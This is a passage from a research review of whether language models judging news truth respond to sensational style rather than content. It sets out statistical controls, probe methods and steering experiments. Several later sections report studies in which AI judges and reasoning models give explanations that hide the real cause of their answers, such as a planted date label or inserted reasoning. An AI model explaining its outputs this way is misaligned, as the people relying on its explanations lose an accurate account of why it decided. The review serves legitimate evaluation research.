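Reversed accuracy = ½ (1 + content effect − style effect)

The style effect is therefore the natural accuracy minus the reversed accuracy, and the content effect is their sum minus 1. For model A, the style effect is 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30 and the content effect is 0.85 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.40. This means a model scores below 50% on the reversed pairing exactly when its style effect is larger than its content effect.

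These formulas can be roughly applied to older tests. In the layer-wise study by Singh and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B correctly classified 86.9% of the original LUN articles and 37.1% of those in the reversed pairing that lowered accuracy most. Treating the originals as the natural pairing gives a content effect of 0.24 and a style effect of 0.50. This is an approximation, because the originals had not been rewritten and not all of LUN's false articles are sensational.

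The interaction between content and style can be large, and it can't be calculated from the two accuracies. The hypothetical suspicious model from earlier flagged 10% of true articles and 80% of false ones when they were written in sober prose, but 80% and 98% when they were sensational. Its content effect of 0.44 is the average of two very different gaps between false and true articles, 70 points in sober prose and 18 in sensational prose. Part of this interaction is a ceiling effect, since the model flagged 80% of sensational true articles and could flag at most 20 points more of the false ones.

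### A small change in F1 and hundreds of changed verdicts

Tahmasebi and colleagues published counts of how LLaMA-3.1-8B's verdicts changed when they rewrote GossipCop articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone. Adding up these counts shows how many of the 792 true and 792 false articles the model flagged in each version:

| Version | True flagged | False flagged | Verdicts changed from original | Macro-F1 |
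|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 159 (20%) | 267 (34%) | | 54.4 |
| Positive | 401 (51%) | 438 (55%) | 501 | 52.3 |
| Negative | 431 (54%) | 505 (64%) | 632 | 54.3 |
| Neutral | 162 (20%) | 201 (25%) | 349 | 48.7 |

The positive tone changed nearly a third of the model's verdicts but lowered macro-F1 by only about two points. The model got 286 articles wrong that it had previously got right, and 215 right that it had previously got wrong, so most of the changes cancelled out in the score. The negative tone changed 40% of the verdicts but moved macro-F1 by no more than a tenth of a point.

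Macro-F1 also makes the neutral versions look harder than the positive ones, although the model's accuracy was almost the same on both (52.5% and 52.3%). Macro-F1 is lower for the neutral versions because the model called most of them true, and the metric penalises one-sided verdicts.

If the neutral versions count as sober and the positive versions as emotional, the content effect is 0.05, the style effect is 0.30 and the interaction is almost zero. Tone therefore affected this model's verdicts on celebrity news about six times as much as truth did. If the pairing were reversed, so that the true articles were positive and the false ones neutral, its accuracy would have been 37%.

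The same calculation on PolitiFact gives a content effect of 0.26 and a style effect of 0.18, but each cell has only about 45 articles. This fits the idea that style matters more where a model's knowledge is weaker. Another possible explanation is that the model's training data included fact-checks of the political claims.

### Sensitivity and threshold

The positive tone made LLaMA-3.1-8B flag more articles as false, whether they were true or false. The model may have become worse at telling false articles from true ones, lowered its threshold for calling any article false, or both.

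Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, separates these two changes. It assumes that each article gives the judge some amount of evidence of falsehood, and that the judge calls the article false if the evidence exceeds a threshold. The amounts form one bell curve for true articles and another of the same width for false articles. If the judge can tell the two kinds apart, the curve for false articles is centred on a higher amount.

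*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means that the judge is reluctant to call articles false. If H is the share of false articles flagged and FA is the share of true articles flagged, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

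The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. For the original GossipCop articles, z(0.337) is −0.42 and z(0.201) is −0.84, so d′ is 0.42 and c is 0.63. The table gives the results for all four versions.

| Version | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Positive | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Negative | 0.24 | −0.23 |
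| Neutral | 0.16 | 0.74 |

The criterion fell sharply with both emotional tones but stayed high with the neutral one, so emotional prose made the model much more likely to call an article false. Sensitivity fell in all three rewritten versions. Each d′ has a margin of error of about ±0.13, which is too wide to rank those versions but small enough that the fall from the original to the neutral version is probably real. Emotion can't explain that fall, so rewriting itself may have made the articles harder to judge.

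Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* how accuracy can hide the criterion. On a test of whether a model should call a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The researchers warn that c also depends on the mix of examples in a benchmark. Comparing c between versions of the same articles is therefore safer than comparing it between datasets.

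A high criterion may also reflect a preference for one answer word. Dong and colleagues checked this by reversing some of their questions. For example, they asked whether using a tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant "use it". A preference for "no" then raises the criterion under one wording and lowers it under the other, and averaging the two removes the effect. In four of the 16 models tested, this preference accounted for most of the apparent caution. Researchers could run the same check on news by asking "Is this article false?" and "Is this article true?" in separate runs.

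### Why a threshold cannot explain results below chance

If a model gives ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts, we can measure its sensitivity even if its threshold is extreme. The usual measure is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen false article gets a higher rating for falsehood than a randomly chosen true one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied this to the related judgement of whether a person or an AI had written a German chat message. In pilot work, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised at most 14% of the messages it had written. Yet its confidence ratings for the whole set had an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. It could partly tell AI messages from human ones, but it rarely answered "AI".

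The smaller GPT-5.4-mini had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, so it usually ranked human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. Laubrock points out that reluctance to answer "AI" can't explain this, because it affects all messages alike.

The same is true of accuracy below 50% on a reversed pairing, which corresponds to a negative d′. Model B's d′ is 2.07 on the natural pairing and −2.07 on the reversed one. Within either style alone, its d′ is zero, and only its criterion (c) changes, from 1.04 in sober prose to −1.04 in sensational prose. Researchers should therefore calculate d′ and c separately for each style. The d′ values then measure the use of content, and the difference between the c values measures reliance on style.

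### Comparing verdicts in pairs

In a rewriting test, the model judges each article twice, before and after rewriting, so the two sets of verdicts are not independent samples. Only the articles whose verdict changed show which way rewriting shifted the model's judgments.

GPT-5.2's verdicts on the 50 true stories in Lai's rewriting test can serve as an example:

| | Flagged after rewriting | Accepted after rewriting |
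|---|---|---|
| Flagged before | 9 | 2 |
| Accepted before | 7 | 32 |

If rewriting had no net effect, each of the nine changes (two corrections and seven new errors) would have been equally likely to be a correction or a new error. The probability of two or fewer corrections would then be (1 + 9 + 36) / 512, or about 0.09. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives the p-value of about 0.18 mentioned earlier. This calculation is the exact McNemar test.

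Nine changes are too few to detect a moderate effect, so a p-value of 0.18 does not show that style had no effect. The same proportions in 100 stories, with 4 corrections and 14 new errors, would have given a p-value of about 0.03. In the larger GossipCop test, the positive tone made LLaMA-3.1-8B flag 260 true articles it had previously accepted and accept only 18 it had previously flagged, a split very unlikely to arise by chance.

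The article should remain the unit of analysis. Ten runs on each of 50 articles aren't 500 independent observations, because an unusual article affects all ten of its runs. Laubrock avoided this mistake by keeping each human text and everything derived from it in one group for all resampling.

### Verdicts that change without any rewriting

DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its verdict on 94 of 249 wrongly flagged stories (37.8%) when Lai reran the identical prompt. The rate across all its verdicts is probably lower, because a group selected for its errors will contain many borderline cases that the model happened to get wrong that time. Lai didn't rerun the 1,172 stories that the model had accepted. If the total number of errors stayed about the same, roughly 94 of those (8%) would have become errors on the second run, and about 13% of all the verdicts would have changed.

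At those rates, rerunning DeepSeek-V3.2 on the 50 stories in the rewriting test would have changed five or six verdicts. Rewriting the stories changed six, three in each direction. The changes in that test may therefore have had nothing to do with style.

Selecting articles by their first verdict is particularly misleading. Without any rewriting, the model accepted 94 of the 249 stories it had first flagged. A researcher who had rewritten only those 249 in sober prose before the second run might have concluded that the new style fixed more than a third of the errors. Researchers should choose the articles before they see any verdicts and run every version several times in the same session. They can then measure how often the model flags each article, and compare the change between versions with the change between identical runs.

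### Paraphrases that keep the tone

Any rewording can change a model's answer, even if the tone stays the same. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, had two small language models answer about 600 school science questions, then paraphrased the questions and left the answer options unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% on the easier set, and Mistral-7B's fell from 84% to 74%. On the harder set, both fell by six or seven points. Some paraphrases added or lost information, so the effect of wording alone may be smaller.

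That test involved neither sensational language nor deception, so rewording alone might explain why a news detector lost six points after a sensational rewrite. The control for this is the *same-register paraphrase* recommended earlier, which rewords the text without changing its tone.

Researchers also need to check that the paraphrase kept the tone. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025) found that some ordinary paraphrases had a different sentiment from the original. These paraphrases still scored highly on BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, so a similarity filter would not have removed them.

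### Suspicion of machine-written text

A detector may also react to the fact that a machine wrote the text. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained detectors on true articles by people, false articles by people and false articles by ChatGPT. The training data contained no true articles by ChatGPT, so machine-written prose always went with the label "fake". These are the results for the detector built on RoBERTa-Large, tested on articles from GossipCop:

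| Type of article | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| True, written by people | 81% |
| False, written by people | 78% |
| False, written by ChatGPT | 99.9% |
| True, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 24% |

The detector called three-quarters of the true articles false once ChatGPT had paraphrased them. After the researchers added paraphrased true articles to the training data, it classified 91% of such articles correctly and also got better at detecting false articles written by people (84%). It had apparently learned to treat machine-written prose as a sign of falsehood because that shortcut worked on the original training data.

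Su, Cardie and Nakov (2024), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, advise developers to train detectors on a smaller share of machine-written news than the test set contains, to compensate for the detectors' bias.

But the bias isn't always in the same direction. The classifier trained on personal stories, described earlier, often labelled invented stories true after a language model had paraphrased them. Das and Dodge tested 17 detectors on claims about COVID-19 and found that paraphrasing made the claims harder for all of them to classify. How a trained detector classifies machine-written prose probably depends on which texts in its training data were machine-written.

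These were all trained detectors. A prompted model might also distrust machine-written prose, even though Laubrock found that such models rarely identify it when asked. To rule this out, researchers should compare a sensational rewrite with a sober rewrite or a same-register paraphrase from the same rewriter, because the human original differs in both tone and author.

### A second rewriter

Das and Dodge's COVID-19 tests show that the measured effect of paraphrasing can depend heavily on which model does the rewriting. Their BERT detector had an F1 of 93.0 on the original claims, 92.2 on GPT's paraphrases, 90.2 on Llama's and 87.7 on those by Pegasus, an older model. A test with GPT alone would have shown almost no effect and missed the 5.3-point drop on Pegasus's paraphrases.

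On the other dataset, the short political statements in LIAR, no type of text was consistently harder for the detectors. They had to choose among six labels, and most had an F1 below 0.26 even on the original statements, so their scores had little room to fall.

A second rewriter should come from a different developer. If the style effect has the same direction and a similar size with both rewriters, one rewriter's habits are unlikely to explain it. If the effects differ, researchers should report both, because averaging them would hide how much the effect depends on the rewriter.

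### An unrelated task on the same rewrites

Singh and colleagues raised the possibility that sensational prose simply confused the model in their experiments. They called testing this with an unrelated task the most important experiment they had left undone, and suggested asking the model to classify the topics of the same rewritten articles. If its accuracy falls as much on topics as on truth, the prose probably confuses the model in general. If it still identifies the topics but calls more of the articles false, the effect is specific to judging truth.

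Researchers should choose control questions that the model answers about as accurately as it judges truth on the original articles, such as which of several similar organisations made an announcement. If the model gave the correct verdict on 75% of the originals but identified the topic of 99%, its topic accuracy might stay near 99% after rewriting simply because the task was so easy. Researchers should also check that each rewrite still contains the answer.

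The results for LLaMA-3.1-8B show why this control is needed. With the positive tone, the model flagged 51% of the true articles and 55% of the false ones, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so the positive rewrites may have just confused it. With the negative tone, it flagged 64% of the false articles. That is too many to explain by even-odds guessing, but a confused model might also tend to guess "fake". A control task on the same rewrites could help settle this.

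### Articles the model has seen before

PolitiFact, GossipCop and LUN are all years old, so a current model may have read the test articles, their labels or the published debunkings during training. Researchers call this *contamination*. It can distort a test of style in two ways:

- A model that remembers that a story was debunked will have a large content effect on that story, but this says little about how it would judge tomorrow's news.
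- If the model recognises an article by its exact wording, any rewrite can make it harder to recognise. Accuracy then falls even if the model doesn't rely on tone at all.

In *TripleFact*, Xu and Yan (2025) tried three ways to avoid contamination. They wrote 200 new stories by hand, half of them true and half false. They also collected claims from the social media platform X every six hours for a week, had the models judge them immediately, and labelled them several days later, when fact-checkers had reached a consensus. Finally, they replaced real names in an existing dataset with invented ones, so that a claim about Pfizer became a claim about "VaxGen".

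To test how much contamination could matter, GPT-4o-mini was deliberately fine-tuned on test material. Its score on the claims from X rose from 0.62 to 0.85 when the material included the labels. Fine-tuning on articles about similar topics, without the test items, left the score between 0.57 and 0.63. The 23-point increase therefore shows the effect of training on test items with their labels, but doesn't estimate how much contamination inflates the scores of ordinary models.

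Replacing the names changed accuracy by no more than about four percentage points in 15 of the 17 models. However, accuracy on that dataset was low with the invented names (14% to 34%), so it had limited room to drop. The method also changes the content, because a claim about an invented company is neither true nor false until the researchers supply a context that decides it. The test then measures how well the model uses that context.

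The safest control uses events from after the model's training data ended, but the false items need careful checking. Kanaan and colleagues asked language models to write misleading stories about such events, and another model selected those that seemed credible and likely to be shared. Two annotators examined 150 of the selected stories and found 114 true, 28 impossible to verify, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. Labelling all 150 false would have counted correct verdicts on the true stories as errors.

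A more reliable method is to start with a true report of a recent event, change one fact by hand, confirm that the new version is false, and rewrite both versions in both styles. If the model isn't given evidence about the event, the content effect may be close to zero, because it has nothing to check the articles against. The style effect is still informative, because if sensational versions get more "false" verdicts here too, the reason can't be that rewriting removed wording the model had memorized.

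### A table of results and the patterns to look for

The measurements and most of the controls fit into one table, which researchers can fill in for each model:

| Version of each article | True flagged | False flagged | d′ | c | Control task correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | | | |
| Original, second run | | | | | |
| Same-register paraphrase | | | | | |
| Sober rewrite | | | | | |
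| Sensational rewrite | | | | | |

They need one copy of the table for each rewriter, and separate copies for older articles and unseen events. If the model flags all or none of the articles in a cell, z is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number flagged and 1 to the total in every cell.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| The model judges content | It flags false articles much more often than true ones in every version, and tone changes neither share |
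| The model relies on style | It flags more sensational than sober articles, both true and false, so c falls; the control task is unaffected |
| Any rewording disturbs the model | The same-register paraphrase lowers d′ about as much as the sensational rewrite does |
| The model distrusts machine-written prose | It flags all the machine-written versions more often than the originals, whatever their tone |
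| Strange prose confuses the model | d′ and accuracy on the control task both fall in the sensational version |
| One rewriter has unusual habits | The difference between tones largely disappears with a second rewriter |
| The model remembers the articles | d′ is high on older originals, lower on every rewrite of them, and near zero on unseen events |
| Verdicts vary at random | A second run changes about as many verdicts as a rewrite does, in both directions |
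| The rewriter damaged the facts | The model flags more true articles after rewriting, but not if researchers keep only the rewrites that passed the fact check |

LLaMA-3.1-8B's results on GossipCop fit at least two of these patterns, so more than one explanation may be right. Its criterion fell with both emotional tones but not with the neutral one, as expected if it relies on style. Its sensitivity fell with all three tones, perhaps because it responds to rewording in general or because it no longer recognised articles it had seen in training. Testing it on a same-register paraphrase and on unseen events would help distinguish between these last two explanations.

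## What models' explanations and internal signals can show

Asking a model why it called an article false takes less work than running rewriting tests, which need many articles and controls. Researchers can also examine the model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes as it processes text, for a signal that separates true statements from false ones.

A model's explanation is new text and may not describe what produced its verdict. For example, a model could label the sensational cannabis story false because of its capital letters but, when asked why, answer that no trial has found such a cure, since that fact was also in its training data. Mistral-7B, as described earlier, praised the accuracy of arguments that contradicted each other.

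### The words models use to explain a rating

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six models rate 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. The models were Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. They compared the models' ratings with those of NewsGuard, whose reviewers rate sites on accuracy, editorial standards and transparency.

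The models matched NewsGuard's ratings for 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on reliable sites. GPT-4o mini classified 32% of these as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. A second service, Media Bias/Fact Check, had rated 916 of the sites. The models often matched more than 90% of its high and low credibility ratings, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick classified about three-quarters of the medium-credibility sites as unreliable.

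Each model also listed keywords for the reasons behind its rating, the parts of the page that had decided it, and the page's subject. In Loru, Nudo and colleagues' *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the study, common reasons included "neutral tone" for reliable sites and "sensational language" for unreliable ones. Subject keywords were much the same for both groups. The team concluded that the models seem to respond to how a site presents its topics, and that their ratings may be based on word associations instead of an assessment of evidence.

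The keywords are weak evidence for this. Two sites can both cover vaccines while one reports the trials correctly and the other invents deaths, so similar topics don't imply similar claims. "Sensational language" may also accurately describe a site that the model rates as unreliable for some other reason.

One such reason could be the site's name. Given only a web address, Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.86 when given the homepage. The GPT model scored 0.77 and 0.79. Much of the agreement with NewsGuard therefore required no text from the site, and the models may have been recalling its reputation, as Loru and colleagues point out. They didn't rewrite any homepages, so their results can't show how much tone mattered. To find out, researchers could vary a site's name and the style of its homepage separately.

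In a further experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50 people each chose and ranked five of six criteria for judging a site. Both ranked factual accuracy first. The people gave more weight than the model to emotional language and professional writing, and less to disclosure of ownership. These rankings suggest that the model relies less on style than people do, but a model may not apply the criteria it names.

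### Judges that do not mention a planted cue

To check a model's explanation, researchers need to know what caused its verdict. They can plant a cue and see whether the explanation mentions it.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose the better of two texts and briefly explain why. The texts were either answers to the same question or short creative pieces. The researchers labelled one text as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels and asked again. The table shows how much more often a model chose the first text when it had the newer date, and how often the explanations mentioned the date.

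| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Date mentioned | Shift, creative texts | Date mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama3-70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on creative texts, 71 points, and never mentioned the date. With 100 pairs, this means swapping the labels changed at least 71 of its choices.

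Four of the six judges never gave recency as a reason for their choice, though it can be a reasonable one when the question is factual, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date. When the labels instead described the author as an expert, a human, a language model or unknown, they came up in the judges' reasons no more than about 2% of the time.

The six judges are all older models, and they could give only a short reason. The cues were labels attached to the text, not features of its style. Researchers could use the same method to study tone by taking articles that reliably get different verdicts in sober and sensational versions, then counting how many of the explanations mention the tone.

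### Reasoning that changes the answer without appearing in the explanation

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning might be a better guide than an explanation written afterwards, but only if it affects the answer.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this by inserting a sentence into the reasoning of three models. They used 50 requests for lists in which one item nearly always appears, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. The inserted sentence told the model to leave that item out and gave either a plausible reason, such as pseudoscientific groups' misuse of Einstein's name, or an extreme one, hatred of humans. The researchers then asked the model why the item was missing.

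| Model | Item listed: no insertion | Item listed: plausible | Item listed: extreme | Reason disclosed: plausible | Reason disclosed: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The inserted reasoning clearly changed the answers, but when the models explained the omission, they often gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

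The disclosure rates may be slightly too low. The number of follow-up questions, 30,000, equals the number of runs with an insertion, so it seems to include lists that still contained the item, where there was nothing to disclose. If only the lists without the item were counted, DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons would rise to at most 63%, and no model's rate for extreme reasons would exceed 20%. Lists of great scientists also have no correct answer, so an inserted sentence may sway them more easily than it would sway a verdict on a known fact.

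Reading and editing a model's reasoning can help researchers test whether the model judges by content or style. If the reasoning mentions a sensational tone, they could delete the remark, let the model continue, and see whether the verdict changes. Reasoning that doesn't mention tone is less informative, because tone may still have affected the verdict. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which biased prompts changed models' answers even though the bias wasn't mentioned in their reasoning.

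### How a linear probe works

A *linear probe* avoids the model's own account altogether. It is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, while the model itself stays unchanged. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, define it this way:

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the list of activations at one layer after the model has read the statement, and μ is the average of h over the training statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, h contains 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number in h − μ by the corresponding weight in w and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability that the statement is true. Researchers call w a *truth direction* because moving the activations along it raises this probability.

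Activations also carry information about wording, so a probe can learn to rely on wording instead of truth, as a fake-news detector can. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones.

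Probes from the early layers had probably learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together, which gives the wrong answer when the sentence contains "not". Probes from the middle layers worked on statements with and without "not". A study that examined only an early layer would have concluded that the model confuses truth with this association, even though later layers separate the two.

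### What the wording predicts by itself

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on short sequences of letters and words from each statement, without any language model. These classifiers are the counterpart of the style-only ones used to check news datasets. Their score is a *floor* that a probe has to beat to show that the activations contain more information than the wording does.

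The floor was close to 50% on most of the truth datasets that Garg checked, but it was 97% to 99% on statements comparing two numbers, so a high probe score on those statements shows almost nothing. A better check is to train the probe on one kind of statement and test it on another. The table compares the floor with the Llama-2 probe results that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
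|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, plain and negated | Translations, negated | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities, plain | Cities, negated | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The top two rows are strong evidence that these models represent truth in a way that carries over to new subjects and sentence forms. In both, the training data included a type of statement and its opposite, so the probe could not rely on a cue that reverses between them. In the bottom two rows, the training data included only one type, so the probe could learn such a cue. A probe trained only on sober true articles and sensational false ones would have the same problem.

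### Typos, odd word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether true and false statements remain separable when their form becomes unusual. They studied ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They added typos or stray punctuation to the statements, negated them, put them in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, or translated them into French or Spanish. They used perplexity to measure how unlike the models' training text each version was.

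A linear probe, a small neural network, and the probability that Llama-3.1-8B itself gave to the answer "true" each separated true from false simple statements in their original form with an AUC of at least 0.96. Separation generally weakened as perplexity rose, across datasets and methods. It weakened at a similar rate on exam questions that the model had answered correctly, so a correct answer did not indicate a more robust representation.

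The team trained new probes on each altered version of the statements, so low scores can't be due to probes having seen only the original wording. Where scores were low, the true and false statements had become harder to separate, at least with these methods. Negation made almost no difference to the neural-network probe when it was trained on negated statements. Probes trained only on plain statements often fail on negated ones, but this is because of how those probes were trained, not how the model represents the statements.

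Resemblance to training text doesn't fully explain the weaker separation, because translation weakened it more than the other changes did but barely raised perplexity. Some of the changes may also have removed information. A typo in a name can make a statement impossible to judge, and a machine translation can be wrong.

Garg shows how much this can matter, using a small model trained to combine the results of simulated studies. When the data became noisier, the probe's score (the share of variation it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the best score that anyone could get from the data, the *ceiling*, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The useful comparison is:

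share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This ratio was (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01), or 78%, before the change and (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09), or 82%, after it. The raw score fell by more than a third, but the representation was no worse. For altered statements, the accuracy of well-informed people who read the same versions could serve as a rough ceiling.

None of the alterations resembles a change from sober to sensational prose. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that natural rewording would be a more realistic test but say it is hard to automate without changing the meaning.

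### A near-perfect probe that fails on paraphrases

Zolfaghari (2026) reports a more severe failure in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. Zolfaghari made two copies of each of five models (1.4 to 9 billion parameters), fine-tuned one copy on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones, then trained probes to tell the "honest" copy's activations from the "dishonest" copy's.

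The best probe for each model had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On reworded versions of 106 held-out questions, the AUC was between 0.52 and 0.59, close to chance. This was true whether the rewording replaced words, changed the sentence structure, or translated the question into another language and back.

This is weak evidence about ordinary models, because the probes learned to distinguish two differently trained copies rather than true and false statements within one model. Before fine-tuning, the same procedure gave an AUC of only 0.72 to 0.84. A control experiment also showed that fine-tuning itself creates a detectable difference. Probes could distinguish two copies trained on random data unrelated to honesty with an AUC of about 0.99 or higher, though that signal mostly lay in a different direction.

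The paraphrase result is also hard to reconcile with another in the same study, where the probes scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on exam questions in biology, history, mathematics and other subjects without any retraining. If they depended on the phrasing of the original questions, they should have failed there too. Zolfaghari reports that the original computing environment was lost, so the fine-tuned copies in the paraphrase test may have had different settings from those in the main experiment. This could explain some of the drop, and testing the replacement copies on the original questions would show how much.

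### Whether the knowledge or the probe depends on wording

When a probe fails on reworded statements, the model may no longer represent their truth clearly, or it may still represent it in a direction the probe hasn't learned. Haller and colleagues' retrained probes suggest that damaged or translated text weakens the representation itself, whereas failures on negation seem to come mostly from the probe, since retraining it or using a later layer fixes them. Zolfaghari did not retrain the probe on the paraphrases, so that result fits either explanation.

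How well a probe generalizes to new statements also depends on its training data. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters and used no question in both the training and test data. Their probes separated correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.97.

Probes trained on a single dataset reached an AUC of only 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. A probe trained on several formats can't rely on a cue that works in only one of them. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets also helped.

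Researchers could apply the same idea to tone by using the four combinations of truth and style. All versions of an article must stay together in either the training or the test data. The two explanations then predict different results:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | If the probe depends on style | If the model's knowledge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober articles | Sober articles | High | High |
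| Sober articles | Sensational articles | Low | Low |
| Sensational articles | Sensational articles | High | Low |
| Both styles | Sensational articles | High | Low |

Unlike the usual test in the second row, the tests in the third and fourth rows can separate the explanations, provided the rewrites preserved the facts and a classifier based only on wording does badly on the same articles. The method requires access to the activations, so outside researchers can use it only on models with public weights.

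### Changing a direction to see whether the verdict changes

Even a probe that works in every style shows only that the model represents whether a claim is true. The model's verdict might still depend on tone.

To test this, researchers can change the model's activations. In *activation steering*, they add a multiple of the direction w to the activations h, giving h + αw, where α sets the strength. Cho and colleagues used steering to change the rate of false answers in Qwen2-7B by 9.1 percentage points. After they removed the relevant directions, a probe could no longer separate correct from incorrect answers. To find out whether the model itself needed those directions, researchers have to ask it for verdicts after removing them.

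Steering can also break the model. When Zolfaghari pushed the activations hard enough to produce a measurable effect, many of the inspected outputs just repeated the same few words. The experiment used 60 questions per setting and found no steady relation between strength and effect, so it couldn't show whether the direction mattered. It helps to use smaller steps and to measure the probability of "true" and "false" directly instead of scoring generated text. A random direction of the same length and an unrelated question about the same article can both serve as controls.

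Researchers could use one set of articles to find two directions in the model's activations, one that separates true from false and one that separates sober from sensational. They could then remove each direction in turn and measure again how much content and style affect the model's verdicts. If the model relies on tone, removing the style direction should shrink the style effect and leave the content effect roughly unchanged. Researchers should also report the angle between the two directions, because they may partly overlap, and removing one would then remove some of the other.

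## How safety tuning and robustness training change reliance on style

Nearly all the studies so far tested fully trained models, so they can't show how safety tuning changed reliance on style. For example, GPT-5.2 rejected 21% of true celebrity stories and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 1.5%, but the two models differ in size, pretraining text and much else besides safety tuning.

### Comparing versions of one model

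To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers could test one model at three stages: the *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, a version tuned to follow instructions, and a version tuned further for honesty and safety. Each would judge the same articles in the four cells that cross truth with style. These invented results show how to read such a test:

| Version | Content effect | Style effect |
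|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Safety-tuned | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Here, instruction tuning improved the model's use of content, and safety tuning made it rely more on style. Both effects are differences between cells, so neither would have changed if safety tuning had only made the model more suspicious, flagging 10 percentage points more of the articles in every cell.

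A base model may continue an article instead of answering a question about it, so researchers could end the prompt for every version with "This article is" and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word. If the base model needs examples, the prompt should include one for each combination of tone and truth, so that the examples don't teach the model to associate the two.

Developers may also mix safety data with other instructions, which leaves no separate safety stage to test. In that case, researchers could tune two copies of an instruction-following model, one on safety data and the other on the same amount of ordinary data.

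None of the studies covered so far makes this comparison. Two others make part of it.

### Before and after instruction tuning

In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) compared four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their base versions. They used multiple-choice questions that a model could answer correctly on its own, added a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer, and measured how often the model switched to that answer. The paragraph appeared either in a message from the user or in an earlier message from the assistant.

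All four base models switched most often when the paragraph came from the assistant. After instruction tuning, three of the four switched most often when it came from the user. Han and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models more susceptible to users' misinformation.

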